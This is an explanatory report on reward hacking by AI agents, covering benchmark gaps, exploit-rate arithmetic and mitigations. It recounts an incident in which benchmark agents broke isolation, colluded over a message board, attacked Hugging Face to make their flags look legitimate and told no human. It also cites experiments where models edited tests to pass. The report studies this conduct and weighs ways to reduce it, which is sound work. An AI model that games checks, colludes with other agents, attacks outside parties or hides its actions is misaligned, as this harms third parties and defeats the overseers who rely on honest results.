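Part of the conflict comes from what each benchmark counts. SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. Zhao and colleagues treat the difference between the two pass rates as reward hacking, but they found deliberate exploits like the stored answers were rare. The difference usually came from features that worked separately but failed together. In one database program, each type of query passed its own test, but a query combining several of them failed.

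That is often just unfinished work, which is more common with weaker models. Unfinished work probably also partly explains why the gap grows with task size. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program.

The benchmarks also differ in whether an honest pass is possible. Suppose a weak model has an honest pass rate of 1% per attempt on a solvable task and an exploit rate of 0.5%, and a strong model has 40% and 1%. With ten attempts each, they end with an exploit this often:

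| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable task | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| Impossible task | 4.9% | 9.6% |

The stronger of two models is better at finding exploits, but on a solvable task it usually finds the solution first. Cheating would therefore fall with capability on a benchmark of tasks the stronger model can solve, and rise on a benchmark of tasks neither model can solve. Gabor and colleagues found a downward trend, but they note that their problems stay the same while models improve, so cheating may have moved to harder tasks.

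Training also affects how often agents cheat. In Thaman's standard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.5% of the time and never used an exploit, while o3 succeeded 87.9% of the time and used exploits in 11.8% of cases. Capability alone is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will cheat.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) repeats an estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. The benchmark's designers hadn't intended this.

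OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents mainly sought information about how the benchmark's scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier runs. Since July 9, the agents had had a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so they would have received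 a perfect score if they had submitted the flags. They spent about three more days looking for a way to make a pass look legitimate, until most of their runs ended early on July 12.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part, calling the activity malicious, and another limited what it would do. But over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours joined the attack. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

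The agents already had the right flag but attacked an outside company to improve their chance of getting credit for it. We can read this as maximization. An agent that maximizes its probability of passing always has a reason to keep going, because it can try to raise a 95% chance to 96%.

But the agents may have wanted only a pass and believed they didn't have one yet. A satisficer also keeps working until it meets its threshold. The task was pass/fail, so there was no higher score to pursue. The agents thought a pass required a flag with a legitimate history, and METR never saw them find a general way to fake one. This explanation fits their stated reasoning somewhat better, but the incident can't settle the question because the agents never reached the point where a satisficer and a maximizer would behave differently. Researchers could rerun the task in a sealed environment, tell the agents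 that the flag alone is enough, and see whether they stop.

Neither reading fully explains why some agents ran experiments that might help the others but were likely to ruin their own task. Several thought they had already lost their chance of passing, but others described the choice as altruistic. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior. MIRI puts more weight on what training had rewarded. Earlier OpenAI models had exploited an internal system for over two months while training continued, and MIRI argues that this reinforced working together to find exploits.

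The number of agents probably mattered too. If only one agent in 10,000 would find a way to contact the others, a run with 20,000 agents has an 86% chance of containing at least one that does. And unlike in best-of-$n$, one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others.

METR's investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They say the model made errors and sometimes described the agents' behavior too charitably. OpenAI also selected most of the transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched.

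### What lowers the rates

Clearer instructions, permission to give up and closed loopholes have each reduced cheating in experiments. The first four rows of the table come from Zhong and colleagues, and the last comes from Thaman.

| Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, GPT-5 on short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions, GPT-5 on software projects | 66% | 54% |
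| Option to stop and ask for a human, GPT-5 on software projects | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, o3 on software projects | 49% | 12% |
| Closed loopholes, average over all models | 6.5% | 0.8% |

Simply telling a model not to cheat may not be enough. The loosest instructions for the short problems already said not to modify the tests. The strictest ones also said that if the model found a faulty test, it should stop and explain the fault, and not tailor its code to pass. In METR results from 2025 that MIRI reprints, the cheating rate was 80% with the original prompt. It stayed at 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added and fell to 70% with "Please do not reward hack". It was 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. None of these additions told the model what to do if it couldn't succeed honestly, but the experiments used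 different tasks, so this may not be why their results differed.

The threshold argument may explain why permission to stop helps. If only a pass counts as finishing, an agent with an impossible task can finish only by cheating, but it can finish honestly if a report that the task is faulty also counts. The option did little harm on ordinary tasks, where an agent might have used it to avoid solvable work. But it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models, so its benefit depends on how readily a model uses it.

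Closing loopholes makes exploits harder to find. Thaman's changes included stricter checks on outputs, protected scoring files and less access to files the task didn't require. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Zhong and colleagues brought cheating close to zero by hiding the tests, but this also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped them from passing by editing tests, but other exploits still worked.

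MIRI warns that agents often escalate when developers block an easier way to cheat, and Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits. In the formula, closing a loophole lowers $b$ and leaves $a$ unchanged. If $a$ is zero and $b$ falls from 1% to 0.1%, an agent with 100 attempts cheats about 10% of the time instead of 63%. With 1,000 attempts, the rate returns to 63%. An agent that keeps trying can therefore cancel much of the benefit, unless it is allowed to stop.
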